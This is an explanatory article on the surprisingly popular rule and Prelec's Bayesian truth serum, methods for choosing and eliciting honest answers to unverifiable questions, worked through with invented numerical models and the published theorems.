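# The surprisingly popular answer and the Bayesian truth serum for questions that cannot be checked

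## Judging answers when there is no answer key

The surprisingly popular rule and the Bayesian truth serum are two methods for getting good answers from a group when nobody can look the answers up. In both, each respondent answers a question and predicts how the rest of the group will answer it. Dražen Prelec, a behavioural economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), introduced the truth serum in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004). It is a way of paying respondents so that honesty earns the most, provided the others are honest too. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) added the surprisingly popular rule, which picks the answer that is more popular than the group predicted.

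A group needs such methods more for some questions than for others. Anyone can check in an atlas whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). The question of whether humanity will survive past 2100 also has an answer, but it will come too late for anyone who wants to score forecasts this year. There is no set date when we will learn whether there are moral facts, meaning truths about right and wrong that hold whatever anybody thinks of them. Philosophers who disagree about whether moral facts exist also disagree about what would count as a check.

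The survival question has another problem. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment schemes, gives the example of an adviser who must estimate the chance that a firm will go bankrupt this quarter, and whom the firm will pay when the quarter ends. The adviser will be paid only if the firm survives, and so does best to report zero risk whatever the real risk is. Forecasters asked about human extinction have the same incentive, because they can be paid only if humanity survives.

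A question is unverifiable if nobody has an accepted way to check its answer when the answers need to be scored. Lehmann's examples include whether a patient drank alcohol during a drug trial and what a policy would have done if a government had adopted it. Questions about state capitals are verifiable, which makes them useful for testing a method. An experimenter can apply the method without the known answers and then use them to check whether it worked, which isn't possible for questions about moral facts.

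### What an outcome makes possible

A strictly proper scoring rule is a good way to pay for forecasts when the outcome will be known soon enough. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a scoring rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true probabilities, and as strictly proper if any other statement gives them a worse expected score. The logarithmic rule, which is strictly proper, scores a forecaster by the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. Scores are zero or below, and nearer to zero is better.

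Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 90% likely, and her score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she says 90%, her expected score is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.33. If she hedges and says 65%, it is 0.9 × ln 0.65 + 0.1 × ln 0.35, or about −0.49. Overstating her confidence also lowers it, to about −0.47 if she says 99%. In general, someone who believes *p* and says *q* has an expected score of *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* = *p*. Forecasting platforms use rules of this kind. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, and Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score, which is based on squared errors.

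Proper scoring rules require the scorer to know the outcome, since a forecaster who gives an event probability *q* gets ln *q* if it happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it does not. But a small chance of finding out is enough. Lehmann points out that multiplying a proper score by the probability of a check leaves the incentive to be honest intact, so a funder could pay for honest opinions on whether ten studies will replicate while having only some chance of rerunning one of them. Moral facts have no chance of being checked, so the expected score is zero whatever the respondent says.

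Lehmann therefore advises using proper scoring wherever the truth is available. Another advantage of proper scoring is that the report that maximizes a person's expected score does not depend on what anyone else reports. When the truth is unavailable and respondents' pay depends on one another's answers, they are playing a game that can have bad solutions.

### Paying for agreement

When there is no outcome to check an answer against, the easiest substitute is another person's answer. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a computer game on this idea in 2004. Two players who could not communicate saw the same picture, typed words for it, and scored when their words matched. The game collected labels for over a hundred million images when computer vision needed labelled images and few were available.

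In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) imagine a player who is rewarded for matching her partner's answer. She recognises a woodcock but types "bird" because she doubts that her partner will recognise it. They prove that, in general, rewarding agreement supports an equilibrium in which people report only what follows from their common knowledge, meaning what all of them know, know that the others know, and so on, and leave out whatever only one of them knows.

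On a yes-or-no question, common knowledge may be little more than an idea of which answer is more popular. Suppose a panel of philosophers is asked whether there are moral facts, and each member gets a dollar if her answer matches that of a randomly drawn colleague. A philosopher who thinks that there are none, but expects 60% of the panel to say that there are, would earn 40 cents on average by answering honestly and 60 cents by giving the opposite answer. If the whole panel shares her expectation and reasons as she does, everyone answers "yes", and the organiser learns only which answer the panel already expected to be more popular. The incentive to misreport is strongest for people who know something that the others don't.

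Paying people when their answers agree does produce honesty if each person thinks the other most likely observed the same thing she did, a condition given in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025). Two camps that each believe they are the majority would meet this condition, but an expert minority that has the right answer and expects to be outvoted does not.

In an experiment that Lehmann describes, however, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 online respondents ten forecasting tasks. They told one group that it would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record. Its forecasts were almost as accurate as those of a group scored on real outcomes, and the difference was not significant. So paying for agreement can work well when the target is a group that everyone takes to be close to the truth. Lehmann doubts that it would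 draw out private knowledge that the superforecasters lacked. There is also no agreement on who the superforecasters are for moral facts.

Waggoner and Chen also show that a payment scheme with no way to check answers can elicit only common knowledge unless its designer makes assumptions that limit what respondents may know and believe. The truth serum does better by relying on such assumptions.

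### The same evidence, once per voter

An organiser could do without payment, trust people to be sincere, and count votes, but sincere votes can still produce a wrong answer. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals, mostly gallery managers, to judge the market price of 90 twentieth-century artworks. The average professional had a 30% chance of putting a $100,000 piece above $30,000, and the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Professionals know that expensive pieces are rare and sensibly rely on that fact when judging an unfamiliar work, so a vote count includes the same fact once for every voter.

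A small model with invented numbers shows exactly how the mechanism works and introduces most of the terms that both methods use. Ten appraisers know that one painting in ten of a certain kind is expensive, so they all start from odds of 1 to 9. These shared probabilities, held before anyone looks at the painting, are the *common prior*. Each appraiser then looks at the painting and forms a good or a poor impression. That impression is her *signal*, the private evidence that shapes both her answer and her beliefs about other people's answers. Expensive paintings make a good impression 75% of the time and cheap ones 25% of the time. The last assumption is *conditional independence*, which means that once the true price is fixed, one appraiser's impression gives no further information about another's.

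Suppose seven impressions are good and three are poor. A good impression triples the odds that the painting is expensive, from 1 to 9 up to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%, so those seven appraisers vote "cheap". The other three, whose odds have dropped to 1 to 27, also vote "cheap", more confidently, and the vote is unanimous. Yet someone who could see all ten impressions would multiply the prior odds by 3 seven times and divide them by 3 three times, and get odds of 9 to 1 that the painting is expensive.

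Weighting the votes by confidence does not help here, since all the confidence is on the same side. Each appraiser's confidence already includes the prior, so adding up ten confidences counts the prior ten times. The remedy is to count the prior once and each signal separately, but an organiser who sees only votes cannot tell the prior from the signals. The remedy also depends on the signals being conditionally independent. If the seven admirers had read the same flattering review, their seven good impressions would provide little more evidence than one, and odds of 9 to 1 would be far too high.

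### One's own opinion as a sample of one

Respondents can supply some of what the organiser is missing, because their signals also affect how they expect others to answer. A *vote prediction* is a respondent's estimate of the share of the group that will give each answer. For some years, many psychologists treated it as a mistake for this estimate to depend on the respondent's own answer.

In the classic demonstration, published in 1977 as *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Those who agreed estimated that 62.2% of students would do it, while those who refused estimated 33.0%. They interpreted this gap as an egocentric bias in which people overestimate how common their own choices are. A similar gap appears in a laundry detergent example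 on the research blog Data Colada. Shoppers who had bought detergent guessed that 69% of others had bought it, and non-buyers guessed 29%. The true figure was 42%.

Robyn Dawes argued from 1989 onwards that both groups can be reasonable, even though they cannot both be right. *A message from psychologists to economists* (Dawes, 1999) compares them to two people who each draw one chip from a bag of red and blue chips in unknown proportions. One draws blue and the other red, so they should now give different estimates of the share of blue. If the first draw should not change an estimate, then neither should the second or the third, and by the same reasoning nobody could learn anything from a sample of 100,000. A person's own response is likewise a sample of one. Dawes answers the objection that a person is not a random draw from the student body by asking why that person should be any less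 informative about Stanford students than the previous participant was.

In *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, Vanberg (2019) makes the argument with a model much like the appraisers', but with even starting odds. If each person's signal matches the true state with probability *p*, then a person should expect anyone else to share her signal with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For *p* = 0.75 that is 62.5%, so people with opposite signals each expect 62.5% of others to share their answer, and neither group is making an error.

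People can expect to be in the minority and still expect their opinion to be more common than those who disagree with them would. Among the ten appraisers, one with a good impression should expect about 38% of her colleagues to share it, while one with a poor impression should expect only about 27% of them to have a good one.

Dawes concedes that a "truly" false consensus can exist, when people give their own response more weight than they would give a stranger's. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, tested for this by having 122 students respond to 40 statements from a personality inventory and then estimate how many people in general would agree with each. The students tended to overestimate agreement with the statements they endorsed themselves, even after a warning about the bias, and even when they saw the correct figure after every estimate. Payment seems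 to make a difference. Engelmann and Strobel (2000), in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears*, paid for accurate estimates, and the effect vanished in rounds where participants also saw some of the others' choices; if anything, people gave their own choice too little weight. In a follow-up, *The False Consensus Effect*, Engelmann and Strobel brought the effect back just by making the information take a little effort to retrieve.

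The truth serum depends on people who hold a view expecting it to be more common than people who reject it do. This difference in expectations seems rational but often too large, because people give their own view too much weight. The excess weight adds error to the vote predictions, and how much damage it does is an empirical question.

### Sincerity, selection and training

Discussions of getting the truth out of a crowd conflate three tasks. One is getting sincere reports, which is the purpose of the truth serum. But sincere reports can be false. Most of the people who told Prelec and colleagues that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania presumably believed it.

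The surprisingly popular rule addresses a separate task, choosing the right answer from the reports. It can work without paying people for honesty when they have no motive to lie. One group that answered the state-capital questions, 51 business students, received only feedback on the results. On a contested question, however, a respondent could help her favourite answer by dishonestly predicting that few people will choose it. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the truth serum alongside the rule to guard against this.

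Another task is to supply a target for training an AI, meaning a score for each of the model's answers that the training process pushes upwards. A selection rule only needs to be right about most of the questions people happen to ask, but a training target also has to stay accurate as the model's answers shift towards whatever scores well, including anything that scores well by mistake. The picture-labelling game shows the danger. Its labels were cheap, plentiful and mostly accurate as far as they went, but a model that learned from them to label woodcocks would learn to answer "bird" rather than "woodcock".

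## Choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted

For a question with two possible answers, the surprisingly popular rule uses each answer's *surprise gap*, which is its actual share of the votes minus the average share the group predicted. If 30% of a group answer "no" and the group predicted 20% on average, "no" has a gap of +10 percentage points and "yes" has a gap of −10. The two gaps always add up to zero, so unless both are zero, exactly one answer has a positive gap. The rule picks this *surprisingly popular answer* even if most people voted for the other one.

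The rule is justified by a proof that, under certain assumptions about what respondents know, the group can only underestimate the support for the true answer. The proof is needed because it isn't obvious that people would underestimate the support for a correct answer more readily than for a mistaken one.

### Philadelphia

Prelec and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model of the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?", using made-up numbers. The model has two possible worlds, one for each answer. In the yes world, where Philadelphia is the capital, 20 out of 21 people would vote "yes". In the no world, some people have heard that the capital is Harrisburg, so only 2 out of 3 vote "yes". Philadelphia is large and famous, so before searching their own memories all respondents give the yes world a probability of 7/12. They all know these three numbers, but they don't know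 that they are in the no world.

Each respondent's signal is whatever she remembers, and in this model it determines her vote. It is also evidence about which world she is in. The chance of being in the yes world and getting a "yes" signal is 7/12 × 20/21 = 10/18. The chance of being in the no world and getting a "yes" signal is 5/12 × 2/3 = 5/18. A yes voter should therefore think the yes world is twice as likely as the no world, so her confidence in "yes" should be 2/3. For a no voter, the chances are 7/12 × 1/21 = 1/36 for the yes world and 5/12 × 1/3 = 5/36 for the no world, so her confidence in "no" should be 5/6.

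To predict the vote, each respondent averages the yes shares of the two worlds, weighting each world by how likely she thinks it is:

- A yes voter predicts 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7, or about 86% voting "yes".
- A no voter predicts 1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7, or about 71%.

Two thirds of the group vote "yes", so the average predicted share of yes votes is 2/3 × 6/7 + 1/3 × 5/7 = 17/21, or 81%. The actual share is 67%, which is 14 points lower. The share of no votes is therefore 14 points higher than predicted, and the rule correctly picks "no", the answer of an expert minority.

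The rule would also have worked if Philadelphia had been the capital. Then 95% would have voted "yes", more than the average prediction of 85%, so "yes" would have been surprisingly popular.

### Columbia

A model of another question, "Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina?", has different starting numbers. Columbia is not especially famous, so the prior for "yes" is only 1/3. If it is the capital, 2/3 of people vote "yes", and if it is not, 1/6 do. Columbia really is the capital. The same calculations give these results:

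| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | no | yes |
| Actual share voting "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in "yes" | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of no voters in "no" | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Yes share that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Yes share that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Average predicted yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |

Prelec and colleagues chose the numbers so that the two questions would have the same votes and confidences and differ only in the predictions. Any method that relies on votes and confidences alone must therefore give the same answer to both questions, and one of those answers will be wrong. Weighting the votes more cleverly or asking more people would not change this.

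Their Theorem 1 shows that this problem is general. For any votes and confidences a group reports, and any answer we choose, we can construct a model in which that answer is true and ideal respondents would report exactly those votes and confidences. To construct it, we divide the share of each kind of respondent by the probability that respondents of that kind give to the chosen answer. The results, rescaled to add up to one, are the prior probabilities of the signals, and the rest of the model follows from these and the reported confidences.

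To build a model in which "yes" is true, the organiser divides each group's share of the vote by the probability that group gives "yes". The result is (2/3)/(2/3) = 1 for yes voters and (1/3)/(1/6) = 2 for no voters. Scaled to sum to 1, these become the prior probabilities of the two signals, 1/3 and 2/3. The prior for "yes" is then 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 1/3. This is the Columbia model. The same steps with "no" as the chosen answer give the Philadelphia model. The construction fails only for an answer that some respondents have ruled out, because it would require dividing by zero.

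Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, call this an identification problem. The same data fit more than one truth, so collecting more of the same data does not help. The organiser of the art appraisers faced a version of this problem and could not separate the prior from the signals. Vote predictions help because they depend on the prior in a different way from the votes.

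### Why the true answer beats its prediction

Theorem 2 proves that the rule works for two answers. Call the answers A and B, and suppose that A is true. Let *a* be the share of people who vote for A, and let *b* be the share who would vote for A if B were true. In the Philadelphia model, A is "no", *a* is 1/3 and *b* is 1/21.

The proof begins by showing that *a* is larger than *b*. It assumes that people vote sincerely and use the same cutoff, such as 50%, voting for A if they think its probability is above the cutoff and for B if they think it is below. It also assumes that they share a common prior and update it by Bayes' rule. The prior probability of A must then be an average of the probabilities that people will have once they have seen their signals. Everyone who votes for A is above the cutoff and everyone who votes for B is below it, so as long as there are some of each, the average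 lies between the two groups. A voters therefore give A a higher probability than the prior, so a vote for A is evidence for A. By Bayes' rule, a vote for A multiplies the odds of A by *a*/*b*, so *a*/*b* must be greater than one. In the Philadelphia model, the prior odds of "no" are 5 to 7 and the no voters' odds are 5 to 1, which is seven times as high. This matches *a*/*b*, since *a* is 1/3 and *b* is 1/21.

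A respondent who gives A a probability of *p* predicts that a share *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* will vote for it. This formula assumes that there are only two possible worlds, that she knows *a* and *b*, and that her signal is independent of other people's given which world is true. Her signal then affects her prediction of their votes only by changing how likely she thinks each world is. Since the prediction is a weighted average of *a* and *b*, and *a* is larger, it is below *a* unless she is certain that A is true.

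If every prediction is at most *a* and some are lower, the average prediction is lower than *a*. If the group is also very large and its members all draw their signals independently from the same distribution, luck averages out and the share voting for A is *a*. This share is higher than the average prediction, so A has a positive surprise gap and the rule picks it.

The proof also works when *a* is half or less. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (Schoenebeck and Tao, 2021) uses a similar model for a department deciding whether to hire someone. Each member interviews the candidate and forms a good or bad impression. Most impressions may be bad even when the candidate is strong, but they are still informative if strong candidates make a good impression more often than weak candidates do.

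The rule requires some people to vote each way, but the ten appraisers all voted "cheap". If they were ideal respondents, they would also have predicted a unanimous vote. Both gaps between actual and predicted votes would then be zero, and the rule would give no answer, even though the appraisers' pooled evidence favoured "expensive".

Changing the cutoff solves this. Suppose the organiser asks the appraisers to vote "expensive" if they think the painting has more than a 10% chance of being expensive, where 10% is the share of such paintings that are. Appraisers with a good impression put the chance at 25%, so they now vote "expensive", while those with a poor impression put it at about 4% and vote "cheap". 70% of the appraisers vote "expensive", but on average they predicted about 34%, so "expensive" is surprisingly popular.

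The rule can also fail when the group is small. With this cutoff, the organiser should expect 30% of votes to be for "expensive" before anyone looks at the painting, since the expected share is 75% for the expensive tenth of paintings and 25% for the rest. The rule picks "expensive" whenever the actual share is above 30%. Four good impressions out of ten would therefore be enough, although the pooled evidence would then be 81 to 1 in favour of "cheap". Ten appraisers looking at a cheap painting have a 22% chance of forming at least four good impressions by luck. Even if ties count as "cheap", the rule would price only about 80% of paintings correctly, whereas calling every painting cheap would be right 90% of the time. With a thousand appraisers the errors almost disappear, since the share of good impressions will be close to either 25% or 75%.

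Prelec and colleagues ran simulations to see how large a group of ideal respondents needs to be. They drew the priors and signal probabilities at random and left out cases like the appraisers', where both signals lead to the same vote. Individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities 86% of the time. The rule was good but imperfect in small groups and almost always right in large ones. Its advantage over majority voting was hard to detect because majorities did so well. With 50 questions and 30 respondents, the advantage was statistically significant in only about 40% of the simulated studies.

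The rule also picks an answer without estimating how likely it is to be right. The surprise gap does not measure confidence. It is 14 points for Philadelphia and 25 for Columbia, but in a large group of ideal respondents both answers are equally certain. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) uses the same possible worlds to estimate probabilities.

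### Three or more answers

With three answers, there can be two positive gaps. Suppose the question is whether the capital of Australia is Sydney, Canberra or Melbourne, and respondents start with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. Suppose also that the votes would split like this, with invented numbers:

| If the capital is | Sydney votes | Canberra votes | Melbourne votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 90% | 5% | 5% |
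| Canberra | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Melbourne | 60% | 15% | 25% |

The capital is Canberra, so the vote splits 60% for Sydney, 25% for Canberra and 15% for Melbourne. Ideal respondents predict, on average, about 76%, 12% and 12%. Canberra gets 13 points more than predicted, and Melbourne gets 3 more. Melbourne gains despite being wrong because the percentages must add up to 100, and some of the votes Sydney was predicted to get go to Melbourne instead.

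Picking the answer with the largest gap would work here, but the proof for two answers does not apply. It relies on every prediction lying between the vote in the actual world and the vote in a single alternative world. With several alternative worlds, a wrong answer may get more votes in the actual world than in most of the others.

Theorem 3 replaces the gap with a *prediction-normalised vote*. To calculate it for Canberra, the organiser takes each answer in turn and divides the share of votes that Canberra voters predict for it by the share that its own voters predict for Canberra. She adds up these ratios, including a ratio of 1 for Canberra itself, and multiplies the total by Canberra's actual share. In symbols, the prediction-normalised vote for answer *k* is

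*V*(*k*) = (actual share of *k*) × Σᵢ [(share of *i* predicted by *k* voters) ÷ (share of *k* predicted by *i* voters)].

By Bayes' rule, each ratio in the formula equals the number of votes for answer *i* expected in advance per vote for *k*. Adding up the ratios for all the answers gives one divided by the share that *k* was expected to get before anyone had a signal. The prediction-normalised vote is therefore an answer's actual share divided by its expected share. In the Philadelphia model, the expected shares were 5/6 for "yes" and 1/6 for "no", so the scores are (2/3) ÷ (5/6) = 0.8 for "yes" and (1/3) ÷ (1/6) = 2 for "no". In the Australian example, they are about 0.8 for Sydney, 2.3 for Canberra and 1.4 for Melbourne.

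By Bayes' rule, if a type of signal turns up twice as often as expected, people who received it give the actual world twice its prior probability. So the answer with the highest score belongs to the voters who give the truth the highest probability, and the organiser can find them without knowing the truth. In the Philadelphia model, people who vote no give the truth a probability of 5/6 and people who vote yes give it 1/3. The ratio of these probabilities is 2.5, the same as the ratio of the two answers' scores, 2 and 0.8.

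These voters are the best informed, but they may still vote for the wrong answer. Theorem 3 rules this out by assumption. It requires one signal for each answer, with everyone voting for the answer that matches her signal, and it requires the people who vote for an answer to give it more probability than anybody else does. Prelec and colleagues give an example that breaks the last condition:

| | Probability of answer 1 | Probability of answer 2 | Probability of answer 3 |
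|---|---|---|---|
| People with signal 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| People with signal 2 | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| People with signal 3 | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Suppose answer 1 is true. People with signal 2 have ruled out answer 3, which makes answers 1 and 2 both more likely. They give answer 1 a probability of 45%, more than anyone else does, but they vote for answer 2 because they think it is even more likely. The prediction-normalised votes for the three answers are in the ratio 40 to 45 to 20, so answer 2 wins. The formula correctly identifies the best-informed people, but the answer they voted for is wrong.

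This failure is realistic because evidence often rules something out. For example, a witness who gives the chauffeur an alibi strengthens the case against both the butler and the cook, and may still suspect the wrong one of the two.

Chen and colleagues construct a similar example in which neither method works. People who vote for the true answer give it a probability of 40%, while people who vote for the two false answers give it 45% and 44%. In a large group, 31% vote for the true answer, but the average prediction is 33%, and both false answers get more votes than predicted. The true answer is therefore surprisingly unpopular and also has the lowest prediction-normalised vote.

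Asking respondents for more information can still reveal the truth in such cases. Prelec and colleagues describe three coins that are equally likely to be in use: one lands heads two thirds of the time, one lands tails two thirds of the time, and one is fair. Each respondent sees the result of one toss. Someone who sees heads assigns a probability of 4/9 to the heads coin, 2/9 to the tails coin and 1/3 to the fair coin. For someone who sees tails, the first two probabilities are swapped. If the coin in use is fair, nobody thinks the fair coin is the most likely, so it gets no votes and no method of counting votes could pick it.

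The solution is to ask respondents for their toss, their probabilities for the three coins, and their prediction of other people's tosses. The analyst can then work out how each coin behaves. People who saw heads give the heads coin twice the probability that people who saw tails do, and the two groups' predictions are mirror images, so this coin must produce heads twice as often as tails. Both groups give the fair coin the same probability, so it must produce heads and tails equally often. Only the fair coin fits the reported tosses, which are half heads and half tails.

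The 2017 paper outlined this method without a formal proof for the general case. *General identifiability of possible world models for crowd wisdom* (Prelec and McCoy, 2022) gives a proof for any finite number of answers and signals, assuming a large group of ideal respondents. But the method requires people to report their signals separately from their answers. This is easy when the signals are coin tosses, but it is harder to say what the signals are when the question is about the price of a painting.

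Chen and colleagues avoid the need to name signals. They ask everyone for a probability for each answer, and ask some people what they expect the group's average probabilities to be. In the Philadelphia model, yes voters give "yes" a probability of 2/3 and expect the group's average to be 59.5%. No voters give it 1/6 and expect an average of 52.4%. If *x* is the average that the group would report in the yes world and *y* is the average it would report in the no world, the organiser has two equations:

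- (2/3)*x* + (1/3)*y* = 59.5%
- (1/6)*x* + (5/6)*y* = 52.4%

The solution is *x* = 64% and *y* = 50%. The group's actual average is 50%, so this must be the no world. With more possible answers, the organiser needs more equations, so there must be at least as many respondents with suitably different beliefs as there are answers. Chen and colleagues prove that this method identifies the true answer in large groups for any finite number of answers, provided that different truths would lead to different average beliefs. They also allow some correlation between people's signals.

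All these methods require respondents to make more predictions as the number of possible answers grows. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) deals with an extreme case, questions whose answer is a ranking. Ten items can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and nobody can predict a vote share for each.

### The best answer given the evidence

In the model, the rule always finds the truth because each additional respondent adds an independent signal, so a large enough group has enough evidence to settle the question. Real groups may lack that evidence, so for real questions Prelec and colleagues claim only that the rule selects "the best answer in light of available evidence".

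For example, suppose a misprint in the only atlas of Pennsylvania gives the capital as Pittsburgh, and an organiser asks people whether Pittsburgh is the capital. Most people have never looked it up, so they say "no" and expect nearly everyone to agree. The few who have looked it up say "yes". If more people say "yes" than the group predicted, the surprisingly popular answer is "yes", which is false. The rule still selects the answer of the best-informed people, but their information is wrong. Their answers are not conditionally independent because they all relied on the same atlas, just as appraisers' answers would not be if they had all read the same review.

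Chen and colleagues' weaker assumption about correlation does not help with this. They say, for example, that it would not be reasonable for a political question on which everyone relies on the same few unreliable news sources.

Prelec and colleagues suggest stating the limitation in the question. The organiser can ask whether global temperature is more likely than not, given current evidence, to rise by more than some amount, instead of asking whether it will. The atlas readers would then be right to say "yes", since the atlas is the best evidence anyone has.

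### When predictions go wrong

Real respondents do not calculate weighted averages of possible worlds, but when there are only two answers, their predictions do not need to be accurate. The method picks the correct answer as long as respondents, on average, predict a smaller vote share for it than it actually gets, and their predictions can still meet this condition despite several kinds of mistake.

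A natural shortcut is to predict the vote in whichever world seems more likely and ignore the other. In the Philadelphia model, yes voters would then predict a 95% yes vote and no voters 67%. The average prediction would rise from 81% to 86%, so "no" would win by more. In general, people who favour the right answer predict the vote correctly with this shortcut, while people who favour the wrong answer underestimate support for the right one. The average prediction for the right answer is therefore still too low, unless everyone already favours it.

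*Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* (McCoy, 2018) considers people who make the opposite mistake and ignore their own signal when predicting. They would all predict 83% "yes" votes for Philadelphia, which is also above the actual 67%. So the rule can work even when people do not treat their own opinion as a sample of one, as long as they know roughly how the vote would go in each world.

Other people may find the prediction too difficult and guess 50%. If everyone does this, the surprisingly popular answer is the majority answer. In the Philadelphia model, with the guessers spread evenly among yes and no voters, the rule still picks "no" until about 46% of the group are guessing, after which it picks the majority's wrong answer. These guesses can stop the rule from correcting a wrong majority, but they will not make it overturn a right one, because a correct answer with more than half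 the votes is more popular than both the guessers and ideal respondents predict.

A more harmful error is for experts to overestimate how many people know what they know. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge, and McCoy points out that it could make the rule fail. Suppose the yes voters in the Philadelphia model predict 86% as before, but the no voters assume most people know that Harrisburg is the capital. If the no voters predict that fewer than 29% will vote "yes", the average prediction falls below the actual 67%, and the rule wrongly picks "yes" because the experts didn't realise they were a minority. The truly false consensus effect that Krueger and Clement found would lead experts towards this error.

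McCoy also describes the "crazy, secret sect objection". The leader of a secret sect has told its members that the world will end tomorrow, and an organiser asks the whole population whether it will. Suppose 1% of people belong to the sect and vote "yes", and everyone else, unaware that the sect exists, predicts that 0.1% will. Even if the members correctly predict 1%, the average prediction is only about 0.11%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular by a wide margin.

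McCoy suggests that the members may have extra information that is wrong, as the atlas readers did. Another possibility is that the population does not share the knowledge the model requires. Outsiders don't know how common the sect's signal is, and members may have started from a different prior. If everyone knew that about 1% of people always belong to some such sect, and expected slightly more to belong when the world was about to end, the average prediction for "yes" would be slightly above 1% and the rule would pick "no". So a secret belief can win without any evidence, just because outsiders underestimate how many people hold it.

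## Paying people for surprisingly common answers

The surprisingly popular rule depends on honest answers, but respondents often have reasons to be dishonest. The Bayesian truth serum encourages honesty by paying more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Prelec proved in 2004 that a respondent who expects everyone else to be honest maximises her expected payment by being honest too. Everyone answering honestly is therefore an equilibrium, called a *truth-telling equilibrium*.

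### The formula

Each respondent picks one answer and predicts what share of the group will pick each answer. Her score is

ln(actual share of her answer ÷ geometric mean of its predicted shares) + *α* × Σₖ (actual share of *k*) × ln(her predicted share of *k* ÷ actual share of *k*).

The first term is the *information score*, which is the same for everyone who gives the same answer. It is positive if the answer is more common than the geometric mean of the predictions. The geometric mean comes from averaging the logarithms of the predictions and converting back, so for 10% and 40% it is 20%, while the ordinary mean is 25%. This makes the information score slightly different from the surprise gap, which uses the ordinary mean. If half of a group predicts a 10% yes vote, the other half predicts 90%, and the vote splits evenly, neither answer has a surprise gap, but both have an information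 score of +0.51.

The sum in the second term is the *prediction score*. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. The organiser knows the vote shares as soon as the survey closes, so she can score the predictions with an ordinary proper scoring rule, here the logarithmic one. A respondent who is unsure of the vote does best to report the share she expects on average.

The organiser chooses the weight *α*, which can be any positive number. In a large group, one person's answer and prediction do not noticeably change the vote shares or the geometric means. A respondent can therefore choose her best answer and her best prediction separately, and the size of *α* affects neither choice. If *α* were zero, nobody would have a reason to predict carefully, even though everyone's information score depends on other people's predictions.

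When *α* is 1, the group's scores add up to zero. The average information score is the sum, over all answers, of the actual share times ln(actual share ÷ geometric mean). The average prediction score is the negative of this sum, so the two cancel. Respondents may dislike a scheme in which they can lose money, and Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities*, suggest adding a fixed fee to everyone's score.

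### Scoring the Philadelphia question

In the invented model of the Philadelphia question, two thirds of the group wrongly vote "yes". Yes voters predict an 86% yes vote and no voters predict 71%. With *α* equal to 1, the scores are:

| | Yes voters | No voters |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of their answer | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Geometric mean of its predicted shares | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Information score | −0.19 | +0.62 |
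| Prediction score | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Total score | −0.31 | +0.61 |

There are two yes voters for every no voter, so the totals cancel, apart from rounding.

The yes voters would have earned more by saying "no", but they had no way of knowing that. If Philadelphia had been the capital, the information scores would have been +0.11 for "yes" and −1.13 for "no". A yes voter thinks this is the actual world with probability 2/3, so she expects 2/3 × 0.11 − 1/3 × 0.19, or about +0.01, from saying "yes". A no voter gives that world a probability of only 1/6. Their expected information scores are:

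| | From saying "yes" | From saying "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes voter | +0.01 | −0.55 |
| No voter | −0.14 | +0.32 |

Each voter does best by answering honestly. The yes voter is honest but wrong and gets a low score, so an organiser should not treat a low score as evidence of lying.

The no voter expects 71% of the group to say "yes", so a payment for matching a random colleague would tempt her to say "yes" too. Under the truth serum, she can still expect to profit from honestly answering "no", because she thinks the others underestimate how many people share her opinion.

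### Why honesty pays

Prelec's proof depends on a second interpretation of the information score. Suppose every respondent learned that one more person had a "no" signal and revised the probability she gives to the actual state of the world. The information score for "no" is the average change in the logarithm of that probability across respondents.

In the Philadelphia model, a "no" signal is seven times as likely in the no world as in the yes world. A yes voter who learned of one more "no" signal would raise her probability for the no world from 1/3 to 7/9, and a no voter would raise hers from 5/6 to 35/36. The natural logarithms of these probabilities rise by 0.85 and 0.15. Since there are two yes voters for every no voter, the average rise is 0.62, which is the information score in the table.

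This works in general because of Bayes' rule and conditional independence. For an answer *j* and a colleague with signal *k*, they imply that

Pr(*j* | world) ÷ Pr(*j* | *k*) = Pr(world | *j*, *k*) ÷ Pr(world | *k*).

The left side is the actual share of answer *j* divided by the share that the colleague predicts. The right side is the factor by which the colleague's probability for the actual world would change if she also knew of a signal *j*. Taking logarithms and averaging over all colleagues turns the left side into the information score, which is why the formula uses a geometric mean.

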